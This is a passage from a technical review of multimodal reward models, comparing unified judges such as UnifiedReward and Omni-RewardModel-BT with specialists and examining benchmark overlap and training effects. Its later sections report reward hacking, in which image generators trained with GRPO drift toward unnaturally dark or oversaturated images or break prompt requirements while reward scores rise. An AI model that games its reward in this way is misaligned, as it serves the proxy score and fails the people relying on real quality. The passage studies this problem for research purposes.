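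When the number of generated-video examples also rose to 20,000 and then 30,000, accuracy on that task recovered to 72.0% and then 72.9%. The other scores barely changed. The 1.7-point drop comes from single training runs and could be partly chance, but the steady fall and recovery make competition between tasks plausible.

Accuracy on each task seems to depend mainly on the task's share of the training examples. Generated videos made up 25% of the examples in the first mixture and 10% in the one that scored 69.8%. They make up 28% of UnifiedReward's full dataset, which may be why the model's accuracy on them is so much higher. A developer who adds a large new dataset may therefore need to repeat examples from the smaller ones, or use only part of the new data.

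Joint training has similarly mixed effects on other kinds of models. *Visual-ERM* (2026) introduces a reward model that compares an original chart, table or vector graphic with a version redrawn from AI-written code, and lists the differences. Compared with training on one kind of picture, training on all three raised the model's strict F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, from 53.6 to 56.4 on tables and from 26.4 to 28.3 on vector graphics. On charts, the score went from 40.1 to 39.9, despite the extra 236,000 examples of tables and vector graphics. The combined dataset was about three times as large as each separate one, so here too the gains may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

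*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and generate them. In a model that shared its weights between the two tasks, training on both improved understanding but made generation worse. Training on both had the opposite effect in a design that separates the modalities. Both abilities improved when the two tasks required the same knowledge, as with vector graphics and 3D space. These models produce outputs instead of judging them, but shared knowledge may also explain why some judging tasks help each other more than others.

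### Omni-Reward's two groups of tasks

Jin and colleagues trained a separate MiniCPM-o-2.6 model on each of three parts of Omni-RewardData: about 74,000 pairs of text answers, 161,000 pairs of answers about images, and 82,000 pairs of generated images and videos. The table compares these models with the one trained on all the data. It leaves out ties because including them gives the trained models an advantage.

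| Output to judge | Base | Text answers only | Answers about images only | Generated images and videos only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.04% | 85.25% | 85.79% | 59.84% | 85.79% |
| Answers about images | 66.05% | 67.20% | 73.72% | 55.35% | 72.79% |
| Answers about videos | 71.58% | 76.84% | 77.89% | 59.74% | 79.47% |
| Answers about sound | 69.76% | 74.55% | 74.25% | 63.47% | 75.45% |
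| Generated images | 58.50% | 51.47% | 47.62% | 67.80% | 67.12% |
| Generated videos | 61.16% | 49.79% | 54.94% | 73.61% | 72.75% |
| Generated sound | 54.80% | 58.08% | 63.64% | 58.84% | 66.41% |
| 3D objects | 54.92% | 56.06% | 57.95% | 77.27% | 77.65% |
| Edited images | 48.79% | 59.90% | 61.35% | 65.70% | 65.70% |
| Average | 62.18% | 64.24% | 66.35% | 64.62% | 73.68% |

Training a model to judge one kind of text answer also helped it judge others. Training on plain text raised accuracy in judging answers about sound by 4.8 points, although the training data included no sound. Training on answers about images worked as well for judging plain text as training on plain text did. But training on plain text raised accuracy in judging answers about images by only 1.2 points, presumably because the model also has to check those answers against a picture.

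Some of this transfer probably comes from learning to follow written criteria. The version trained without criteria was worse than the base model at judging answers about sound, even though it had learned from 183,000 pairs of text outputs.

Training a reward model only on generated images and videos lowered its accuracy in judging text answers by 14.2 points, and training it only on text answers lowered its accuracy in judging generated videos to chance. In UnifiedReward's experiments, by contrast, learning each task improved performance on all the others.

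The type of reward model may explain part of this difference. UnifiedReward still writes its judgments as text, so it can use its base model's abilities on unfamiliar tasks. Omni-RewardModel-BT has a new scoring layer, which learns what a good output is only from the training pairs. After training only on pictures and videos, it has no examples of how to score a poem. MiniCPM-o-2.6 also started well above chance on most tasks, so its accuracy could fall further than LLaVA-OneVision's.

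Training on all the data avoided these losses, but it did not make the model better at the tasks it was trained on. Excluding ties, the full model did not beat the best partial model on text answers, answers about images, generated images or generated videos. It was behind the generation-only model by three pairs on generated images and four on generated videos. The order is the same when ties are included. These gaps are too small to show harm, but with almost four times as much data, the full model should have been ahead if the other tasks helped.

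Jin and colleagues say that training on mixed data makes a model generalise much better across tasks, and the full model's average is 7.3 points above the best partial model's. Most of that lead comes from the full model being good at both groups of tasks. The clearest sign that tasks help one another is the result on generated sound, which none of the training data covers. The full model beat the best partial model there by 2.8 points, or 11 pairs out of 396.

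### Why models that judge one task well tend to judge others well

Jin and colleagues also measured how closely the tasks are related by comparing the accuracy of different reward models. For two tasks *a* and *b*, they calculated the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{\sum_m (a_m - \bar{a})(b_m - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (a_m - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (b_m - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here *a*m and *b*m are model *m*'s accuracy on the two tasks, and the bars mark averages over all models. A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlations were between 0.8 and 0.9 for text, image and video understanding, and mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 for image, video and 3D generation.

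They interpret this as a sign that reward models can generalise within each group. But a high correlation doesn't show that learning one task improves another, because some models are better at everything, and this alone produces a correlation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, is more capable in general than the 3B version and beats it by 19 points on text answers and 21 points on answers about videos. Neither is a specialised reward model, so practice at judging one task cannot have caused the lead on the other.

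To show transfer, researchers have to change a model's training data and measure the effect on another task. The experiments with partial datasets do this. In them, tasks in the same group also help one another more than tasks in different groups do.

### Learning to judge pictures from text

Preference data is much more plentiful for plain text than for images, so Wang, Huo and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B as a judge mostly on text. They began with 40,000 written examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons. The next stage used 20,000 comparisons in which captions written by GPT-5 replaced the images and videos. The model then learned to reproduce its own caption-based reasoning when given the actual image, before a final stage of 20,000 comparisons with real images and videos.

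The finished model averaged 75.9% across the categories of VL-RewardBench. The average was 68.8% without the first stage, which trains on text, and 72.6% without the final stage, which trains on real images and videos. The text training therefore helped more than the final stage. The first stage's 400,000 comparisons contain no images, so their benefit counts as transfer even though the version without them trained on less data. However, removing the first stage also removed the written examples that taught the model how to lay out its reasoning, so the comparisons may not account for the whole gain.

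VL-RewardBench tests only text answers, so this result fits the transfer between text outputs in Omni-Reward. The evidence for generated images is less direct. The full method scored 75.7% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 70.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same multimodal data without the earlier stages, but the researchers did not run this test with only the text stage removed. Still, text training did not seem to harm image judging as it did in Omni-Reward, perhaps because training on real images followed it.

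### An experiment that would separate variety from volume

UnifiedReward and Omni-Reward both provide evidence that learning to judge one kind of text answer helps a model judge another. Neither shows that training on a mixture of tasks improves the judging of generated images more than training on the same amount of generated-image data. Their results conflict on whether learning to judge text answers helps a model judge generated images when it hasn't been trained to judge them.

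A better experiment would keep the number of distinct examples fixed and change only their content. Starting from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, researchers could train one model on 100,000 of LLaVA-Critic's examples and another on 50,000 of them plus 50,000 examples of generated images. If the second model did better on VL-RewardBench, the variety of its examples would be the likely reason. A third model, trained only on the 50,000 LLaVA-Critic examples, would show how much the first gained from having twice as many.

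The same test is possible for generated images. The Pick-a-Pic dataset contains about 851,000 human preferences between images, excluding ties, so a model could be trained on 236,000 different examples of that task alone and compared with UnifiedReward. Both models' training data would need the same ratio of comparisons to single scores, and each model would need to be trained several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

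A further experiment could train a model on 50,000 LLaVA-Critic examples and 50,000 plain-text comparisons. If it scored as well on VL-RewardBench as the model also trained on generated images, the benefit would come from practice at comparing answers, not from a better understanding of pictures.

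## Does one unified model judge better than specialists?

A unified model does not consistently judge better than specialists. UnifiedReward beat every specialist its developers tested, but in other researchers' tests it was the best judge of generated videos and not of generated images. On a newer benchmark, specialists and large general-purpose models that were simply prompted both judged images better than UnifiedReward's successors. The main reason to use a unified model is convenience, since one model is about as accurate across several tasks as a set of older specialists.

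### UnifiedReward and the earlier specialists

Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward with four specialists for generated images and four for generated videos. The table shows the best specialist on each test, excluding ties. It also shows the single-task models the team trained from UnifiedReward's base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Test | Best published specialist | Same base, one task | UnifiedReward |
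|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench images | 68.4% (HPSv2) | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| GenAI-Bench videos | 73.3% (VideoReward) | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.9% (VideoReward) | 62.4% | 79.3% |

UnifiedReward leads the published specialists by 2.5 to 5.4 points. When ties are included, it leads by 1.6 points on images and 6.5 to 8.6 points on videos.

Some of this lead may come from size. HPSv2 is a retrained version of CLIP and VideoReward has two billion parameters, while UnifiedReward has seven billion. The single-task models are comparable in size to UnifiedReward, but they are weak baselines, scoring 3.9 to 11.5 points below the published specialists. Neither column compares UnifiedReward with a strong specialist built on the same base model.

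Jin and colleagues tested UnifiedReward on Omni-RewardBench alongside two image specialists, PickScore and HPSv2, and a specialist for text answers, IXC-2.5-Reward. These are the results without ties:

| Output to judge | PickScore | HPSv2 | IXC-2.5-Reward | UnifiedReward | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 53.49% | 55.12% | 64.19% | 59.77% | 72.79% |
| Answers about videos | 54.47% | 51.58% | 74.74% | 79.47% | 79.47% |
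| Generated images | 69.61% | 73.70% | 51.47% | 68.93% | 67.12% |
| Generated videos | 75.97% | 73.61% | 68.24% | 79.83% | 72.75% |
| 3D objects | 67.05% | 70.45% | 46.59% | 68.56% | 77.65% |
| Edited images | 57.49% | 60.87% | 56.04% | 46.86% | 65.70% |

UnifiedReward was the best judge of generated videos, judging 18 more of the 466 pairs correctly than PickScore. On generated images, it judged 21 fewer of the 441 pairs correctly than HPSv2. With ties included, UnifiedReward still leads PickScore on videos, 70.32% to 66.92%, and trails HPSv2 on images, 59.72% to 63.85%.

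HPSv2 has some advantage on images because its training data, HPDv2, is one of the benchmark's two sources of images. But the training data for UnifiedReward and Omni-RewardModel-BT also included human preferences from that family of datasets, so this overlap doesn't fully explain why HPSv2, a much smaller model, beat both.

Neither UnifiedReward nor the specialist HPSv2 was trained to judge edited images. UnifiedReward was right on 97 of 207 pairs (46.86%), which is consistent with guessing, while HPSv2 was right on 126. A unified model therefore isn't necessarily better than a specialist at a task that is new to both.

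UnifiedReward averages 72.0% on the four tasks it was trained for. Using IXC-2.5-Reward for text answers, HPSv2 for images and PickScore for videos would give 72.2%. That figure slightly overstates the specialists' performance, because the best one for each task was chosen after the results were known. Omni-RewardModel-BT averages 73.0% on the same tasks. Overall, the two unified models do about as well as the group of specialists, but with different strengths.

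### Picking the best of many images

Su and colleagues tried best-of-N selection with four image generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Their own reward model is the two-billion-parameter specialist they trained with CrossPairs.

| Generator | Images per prompt | Su and colleagues' model | Best other reward model |
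|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 50 | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FLUX.1-Schnell | 50 | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| SANA | 40 | Over 80% | About 76% (UnifiedReward) |
| Bagel | 50 | About 83% | Similar (HPSv3) |

The ranking of the other reward models varied by generator. UnifiedReward came second on SANA, but a model near the top with one generator could be in the middle with another. Results with one generator are therefore a poor guide to which reward model will work best with another.

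These tests put UnifiedReward at a disadvantage because they use only its scores for individual images, and whole-number scores can leave several of the 50 images tied for first place. A knockout tournament would use UnifiedReward's ability to compare images and would need only 49 comparisons instead of 50 scores. Su and colleagues scored images separately to treat all the reward models alike, and because single scores are easier to use in training.

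GenEval also doesn't measure which image people would like best. In Su and colleagues' caption tests, UnifiedReward scored 77.2%, well above PickScore's 63.8% and HPSv2's 66.3%. On human preferences, it scored 60.0%, below PickScore's 61.6% and HPSv2's 65.7%. It seems better than the older specialists at checking what an image contains but worse at predicting people's taste.

### General models and the problem with averages

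General-purpose models can judge outputs without any preference training. Omni-RewardModel-BT has a higher overall average than GPT-4o in Jin and colleagues' results, but the averages cover nine tasks for models that accept sound and seven for models that don't. Generated sound was by far GPT-4o's worst task, at 44.53% with ties, and including it lowered GPT-4o's average. The last two columns below show averages recalculated over the seven tasks that every model attempted.

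| Judge | Published average, with ties | Tasks included | Seven shared tasks, with ties | Seven shared tasks, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.62% | 9 | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.54% | 7 | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.12% | 7 | 65.1% | 75.3% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 65.36% | 9 | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.32% | 7 | 59.3% | 67.4% |

With ties, GPT-4o leads Omni-RewardModel-BT by 3.0 points on the same seven tasks, instead of trailing it by 0.7 points. The true gap with ties is probably larger, because the tie threshold favours the scalar model. Without ties, GPT-4o still leads by 1.8 points.

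Omni-RewardModel-BT has an advantage on sound. In the test without ties, it scored 66.41% on judging generated sound, compared with 53.28% for the audio version of GPT-4o. For a developer who needs to judge sound, the results on the two sound tasks are more useful than either average.

UnifiedReward's average is low partly because the average includes plain text, 3D objects and edited images, which were not in the model's training data. On its own four tasks, it scored 72.0%, close to GPT-4o (73.9%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (74.6%) and Gemma-3-27B (73.3%). It also beat every general model on generated videos, where the best of them, GPT-4o-mini, scored 74.89%. PickScore beat them too, with 75.97%, even though it was trained only on images. Training on preferences clearly still helped models judge generated videos when Jin and colleagues ran these tests, but the general models date from 2024 and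 early 2025.

A similar problem affects Multimodal RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of text answers. Omni-RewardModel-BT scored 70.5% overall and GPT-4o 71.5%, but Jin and colleagues give no toxicity result for their model, and toxicity was one of GPT-4o's weakest categories, at 58.8%. The two models' scores also differed much more by category than overall. Omni-RewardModel-BT was 8.7 points better on correctness, 10.6 points worse on general preferences and 13.6 points worse on coding, where its 48.5% was no better than chance.

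### When the training data overlaps with the test

Omni-RewardModel-BT looks much better on VL-RewardBench. Jin and colleagues report that it scores 76.3% overall and 94.2% on hallucination, compared with 65.8% and 67.6% for GPT-4o. However, about 99,000 of Omni-RewardModel-BT's 317,000 training pairs come from RLAIF-V, a dataset designed to reduce hallucination, and VL-RewardBench contains some of the same material.

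Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V. Reward models trained on RLAIF-V led on the full benchmark but not on the other 921 pairs. Omni-RewardModel-BT, whose training data includes RLAIF-V, scored 76.3% overall. If it judged all the overlapping pairs correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be about 68%. Another 12,000 or so of its training pairs come from VLFeedback, which could add to the overlap.

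The reported scores are also inconsistent. Weighting Omni-RewardModel-BT's results by the number of pairs in each category gives 83.7% overall, not the reported 76.3%. Swapping its general and hallucination scores gives 78.0%, which is closer, so the 94.2% reported for hallucination may be the general score. The reasoning score is easier to interpret because the swap doesn't affect it. Omni-RewardModel-BT got 60.4% on reasoning, similar to UnifiedReward's 60.5% and about ten points below GPT-4o's 70.5%.

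The same reward model can get different scores in different papers. The two category averages already given for LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench differ by 4.1 points. Jin and colleagues report a third, 44.0%, which looks like a mistake because the category scores in their table average 50.7%. So a lead of two or three points means little unless the same researchers tested both models in the same way.

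High accuracy on VL-RewardBench may not make a reward model more useful either. The benchmark's developers found that accuracy strongly predicted how well general-purpose judges did at best-of-N selection, but Li and colleagues found no such relationship when they tested scalar reward models on choosing among 16 answers. After they trained one of their models on the captioning system's own errors, it became better at avoiding captions that mention objects missing from the picture, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell.

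### Newer results on Multimodal RewardBench 2

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), released in December 2025, is a better guide to current models. Its four tasks involve generated images, edited images, outputs that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. It therefore covers both understanding and generation, though not video or sound.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o averages 59.7% on the four MMRB2 tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer open model, scored 64.6% with prompting alone. They also turned Qwen3-VL-32B into a scalar reward model without using any human preferences. They left the model unchanged and added one small scoring layer, which they trained to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, such as one that changes a red fence to a blue one. This reward model scored 59.9%, level with GPT-4o but 4.7 points below the prompted Qwen3-VL-32B.

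The scoring layer is unified in a limited sense, because it judges both answers and images after training only on captions. It also needs less compute than the prompted model, since it takes one pass per output, while the prompted model writes a judgment for each order of the two outputs. It beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, so whether it looks better than GPT-4o or just as good depends on the benchmark.

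General models and specialists have the best recent results at judging only generated images. In tests by Kan and colleagues on MMRB2, the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the unified model UnifiedReward-Think-9B by 8.9 points, and their own specialist, RubricRM, beat it by 6.5.

The reported order is different on GenAI-Bench images, where the 7B and 32B versions of UnifiedReward based on Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.0% and 79.0%, compared with about 74% for both RubricRM and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these scores come from different papers, and in Kan and colleagues' own test, UnifiedReward-Think-9B scored slightly lower than RubricRM and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specialist's advantage on MMRB2 is more reliable because one team tested both models, although that team also developed the specialist.

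### Separate models for generating and editing

Some developers in 2026, including RubricRM's, trained separate reward models even for closely related tasks. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces FIRM, which has one model for generated images and another for edited ones, both based on Qwen3-VL-8B.

FIRM reports that vision-language models often miss details when asked to judge an edit but find them when asked to describe it. To create training data for edited images, it therefore used one model to list every difference, obvious or minor, between the original picture and the edited one. Another model received this list with the pictures and the instruction, then gave two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the edit followed the instruction and one for whether everything else stayed the same. If an edit replaced a coffee with a beer but also removed a cake, the list should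 mention the cake so that the second score can reflect its loss.

The existing datasets contained few badly executed edits, so the developers created more by rewriting some instructions so that they no longer matched the edited picture. This produced 370,000 training examples with a better balance of scores.

For generated images, a language model first turned the prompt into a checklist of objects, style and things to avoid. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, then scored the image against the checklist. The second reward model was trained on 293,000 examples, most of them scored this way, with images from five generators.

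The developers tested both models on FIRM-Bench, which has 807 human scores. The table shows the average error in points on the 1-to-5 scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Following the edit instruction | Preserving the rest | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| FIRM's two models | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

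The benchmark contains roughly equal numbers of each human score, so a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B does only slightly better, with an error of 1.12, when it judges whether an edit preserved the rest of the picture. Training reduced that error to 0.73, its largest improvement.

FIRM's models also had smaller errors than the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B on all three measures. But Gemini 3 Pro, without special training, was clearly better than FIRM's models on two measures and about equal on the third. On the harder prompts for generated images, FIRM's error of 0.57 was slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-235B's 0.52.

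Zhao and colleagues compared FIRM only with general-purpose models. Their results show that training for a task helps, but they don't show that generation and editing need separate models. A fair test would require training a third Qwen3-VL-8B on both datasets and comparing it with the two specialists.

TRM, which uses one set of weights for both tasks, was less accurate on each task than RubricRM's two models. This result doesn't settle the question either, because TRM also scores images separately instead of comparing them.

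### A reward model built from an image generator

Specialists can also start from a base model that wouldn't suit a unified judge. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image generator with about eight billion parameters, into a reward model. They reasoned that a model able to produce a realistic picture from a prompt must already represent much of what makes a picture good.

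The generator works with a compressed version of an image, called a latent, and learned to create images by removing noise from latents. A finished image has no noise, so the researchers add a tiny amount to make it more like the generator's usual input:

$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\, z_0 + \tau\, \epsilon, \qquad \tau = 0.005$$

Here *z*₀ is the latent of the finished image and ε is random noise. The noisy latent is 99.5% image, so almost nothing is lost. The generator processes it with the prompt, and the reward model takes the hidden states for the image from four of the generator's 38 layers. It averages the hidden states within each layer, joins the four averages and passes them to a small network that produces the score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss.

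The researchers used the same mixture of training data as HPSv3, a specialist based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This makes the comparison unusually fair, although the base models differ in both size and type. The table shows agreement with human preferences on four test sets.

| Test set | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
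| HPDv2 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| HPDv3 | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

DiT-Reward beat HPSv3 on all four, but by only 0.2 points on two of them. An image generator therefore seems to be about as good a starting point as a vision-language model for predicting preferences. A small scoring network could predict preferences to some extent even with the generator unchanged, and larger generators made better reward models.

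The clearer advantage is speed. If a generator produces latents in the format DiT-Reward uses, DiT-Reward can score them without first decoding them into images. This made it 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3, with similar memory use. With other generators, it first has to convert each image into its own latent format.

DiT-Reward may be worse than HPSv3 at checking whether an image follows its prompt. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used both reward models to train a generator, and they suggest that a vision-language base is better at following text. DiT-Reward also scores only images, so a developer would need another reward model for text answers.

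### The cost of keeping several models

Using several specialists doesn't always take more hardware. HPSv2 and PickScore have roughly one billion parameters each, so combining them with the seven-billion-parameter IXC-2.5-Reward gives about nine billion, compared with seven billion for UnifiedReward. Newer specialists are larger. FIRM's two models total 16 billion parameters, or about 32 GB of weights at two bytes per parameter, and don't judge videos or text answers.

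Specialists are easier to update than a unified model because a developer can replace an outdated image judge without affecting how the system judges videos. Image judges can become outdated as new generators appear. PickScore, for example, is 14 points less accurate on HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, than on HPDv2. Adding a large set of new images to a unified model's training data can lower its accuracy on a task with few examples, as Wang and colleagues found with generated videos, so every task needs testing again after each update.

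A team that only trains an image generator therefore has little reason to prefer a unified model. A unified model is more useful for a system that both answers questions and makes images, because its developers would otherwise need at least two reward models during training. It is also attractive when there is too little preference data to train a good specialist.

Prompting a general model avoids training and updating, but it can be expensive when many judgments are needed. If each training step for FIRM's image generator used 48 prompts with 16 images each, its 600 steps required about 461,000 scores. Gemini 3 Pro's smaller errors could easily justify its price for checking a few thousand images, but a trained eight-billion-parameter judge is most useful for a run as large as FIRM's.

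## Does training against a unified reward model produce better outputs?

Training against UnifiedReward raises most of the automatic scores that researchers use to evaluate outputs. The main papers report no human comparison of outputs before and after training, so it is less clear whether people would prefer the results. In the one experiment that isolates the effect of unification, an image-only reward model produced about 80% as much improvement as the unified model on two of three measures.

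### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Accuracy on test pairs measures how well a reward model judges existing outputs, but during training the generator produces new ones. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates dark images. On a fixed test set, this might make it misjudge one pair in a hundred. During GRPO, the darker images in each group tend to score above average, so the generator learns to make darker images. The next groups are darker, and eventually the generator makes images unlike any in the test set.

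*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the real goal. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example in which 500 steps of training with HPSv3 led to an image that scored highly but broke specific requirements in the prompt. According to the paper, standard image reward models often overrate bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people.

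DPO gives a model fewer chances to exploit the reward model's errors, because the reward model usually judges only one batch of outputs, before training starts.

### Answers about images and videos

Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward to create DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B from the same images and questions that LLaVA-Critic's developers used. The table shows six of the ten benchmarks. LLaVABench appears as LLaVA-in-the-Wild in the LLaVA-Critic results.

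| Benchmark | Before DPO | LLaVA-Critic | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVABench | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| WildVision | 54.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| LLaVABench-Wilder | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| MMBench | 80.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| MathVista | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| TextVQA | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

The paper claims that training against UnifiedReward beat training against LLaVA-Critic on every benchmark, but it scored slightly lower on MathVista. Most of its leads are small. On LLaVABench, it gained 11.1 points, compared with 10.0 for LLaVA-Critic. As with LLaVA-Critic, the large gains are on the benchmarks with GPT judges, of which there are three here. The other scores changed by less than a point.

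LLaVA-Critic's scores of 100.3 and 67.3 match those in its own paper, where the pairs came from five answers per question. UnifiedReward's pairs came from ten answers per question. If Wang and colleagues reused the published scores, the larger pool of answers could explain some of UnifiedReward's lead.

Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 14,000 pairs judged by UnifiedReward raised its accuracy on open-ended video questions from 52.8% to 65.0% on MSRVTT, from 69.7% to 78.3% on MSVD and from 51.9% to 59.7% on TGIF. Training the same model on an existing set of 17,000 preference pairs gave 56.8%, 72.8% and 54.9%. UnifiedReward had an advantage here because it had trained on most of that existing set, so it was judging answers to questions from its training data.

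Multiple-choice scores rose only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.4% on LongVideoBench, from 63.3% to 63.5% on Video-MME, and from 70.9% to 72.3% on MLVU. Wang and colleagues point out that their DPO data contained no multiple-choice questions, which may explain the small gains. Another possibility is that the model understands videos little better than before but writes answers that the judge accepts more often. GPT-3.5 judges the open-ended tests without access to the video. It checks whether the model's answer matches the correct one in meaning, and a longer answer has more chances to match.

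### Generated images and videos

For image generation, the developers trained SDXL-Turbo on 14,000 of UnifiedReward's preference pairs, made from SDXL-Turbo's own images for Pick-a-Pic prompts. This raised its ImageReward score from 0.82 to 1.05, while training on Pick-a-Pic's human preferences raised it to 0.93. The human preferences may have helped less because they concern images from older generators, so they provide less information about SDXL-Turbo's mistakes.

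Training the video generator T2V-Turbo with a unified reward model raised its total score on VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality and fit to the prompt, from 80.95 to 82.10. Training on VideoDPO's pairs gave 81.80. Nearly all the improvement with the unified reward model was in quality, which rose from 82.71 to 84.11. The score for fit to the prompt rose only from 73.93 to 74.06.

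To compare sources of preferences, the developers trained SDXL with the same method and changed only the judge that chose the pairs.

| Judge | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 59.12 | 32.98 | 0.92 |
| Image-only reward model | 66.12 | 33.46 | 1.04 |
| UnifiedReward | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |

The image-only model produced 79% of UnifiedReward's gain on PickScore (8.3 of 10.5 points) and 80% on ImageReward, but only 46% on HPSv2. Most of the gain on PickScore and ImageReward therefore doesn't need unification. The remaining gains may not come from unification either, because the developers gave both models the same training budget but may not have given them the same number of distinct examples. Their single-task comparisons have the same problem.

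### Reward models judging reward models

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned to judge images from human preferences, as UnifiedReward did. If all four overrate the same qualities, such as high contrast, training against one will raise the scores from the others even if people don't like the images more. GPT-4o's pairs may have scored low because GPT-4o is a worse judge, or because its preferences differ from those the three measures learned.

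UnifiedReward may also share training data with HPSv2. Wang and colleagues cite the same dataset for both, but the work they cite is a collection of votes from 2024, a year after HPSv2 came out, so the extent of the overlap is uncertain. The link to PickScore is clearer, because SDXL-Turbo's training prompts came from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

Human evaluation can reveal differences that such scores miss. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with a method that uses an adversarial reward. The two had similar benchmark scores, but with PickScore as the reward, the adversarial method's images won 70% of human comparisons on image quality. With a reward for legible text, they won 85.3% on aesthetics. These were specialist rewards, as was PIGReward, which annotators also tested by judging images it helped produce.

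### Higher scores and darker images

Wang and colleagues also used UnifiedReward's scores to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO. The ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.38, and an automatic aesthetic score rose from 6.13 to 6.31. The CLIP score, which measures fit to the prompt, barely changed (34.43 compared with 34.40). Training with HPSv2 lowered it to 33.35, and training with PickScore lowered it to 33.61, so UnifiedReward seems to have made the images more appealing without reducing their fit to the prompt.

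*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which several of UnifiedReward's developers co-wrote, reports that images became unnaturally dark as their UnifiedReward scores rose. Training with HPSv2 as the reward instead made images badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. Stopping training early can limit such damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't address the cause.

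The table shows results reported in *Pref-GRPO* for FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether the images meet them.

| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
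| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Think win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The last two columns can be misleading. Training with HPSv2 raised both scores even though the images became oversaturated and followed their prompts less well. The UnifiedReward row has the same ImageReward and aesthetic scores as the original UnifiedReward paper, so the improvement reported in that paper may have been measured on the same generator whose images turned dark.

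Still, training with UnifiedReward's scores raised the generator's GenEval score by 4.4 points and its UniGenBench score by 2.3. These tests check what an image contains instead of predicting whether people will like it, so they are better evidence of a real improvement. Human annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 400 UniGenBench requirements, and the majority agreed with 83% of them. The annotators did not compare the trained generator's images with the original's.

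### Win rates instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the darkening to GRPO magnifying small differences in score. GRPO calculates each image's advantage by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is small when the scores are close together.

The proposed solution is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

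*G* is the number of images, and the sum counts the images that image *i* beats. Here is an invented example with four images whose scores are almost the same, assuming the image with the higher score wins each comparison.

| Image | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.10 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 3.11 | −0.53 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 3.12 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
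| D | 3.15 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.34 |

Scores of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5 would give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, although their gaps are 50 times as large. GRPO therefore favours D just as strongly whether it is much better than the others or better by only 0.03 points, a difference that could be noise.

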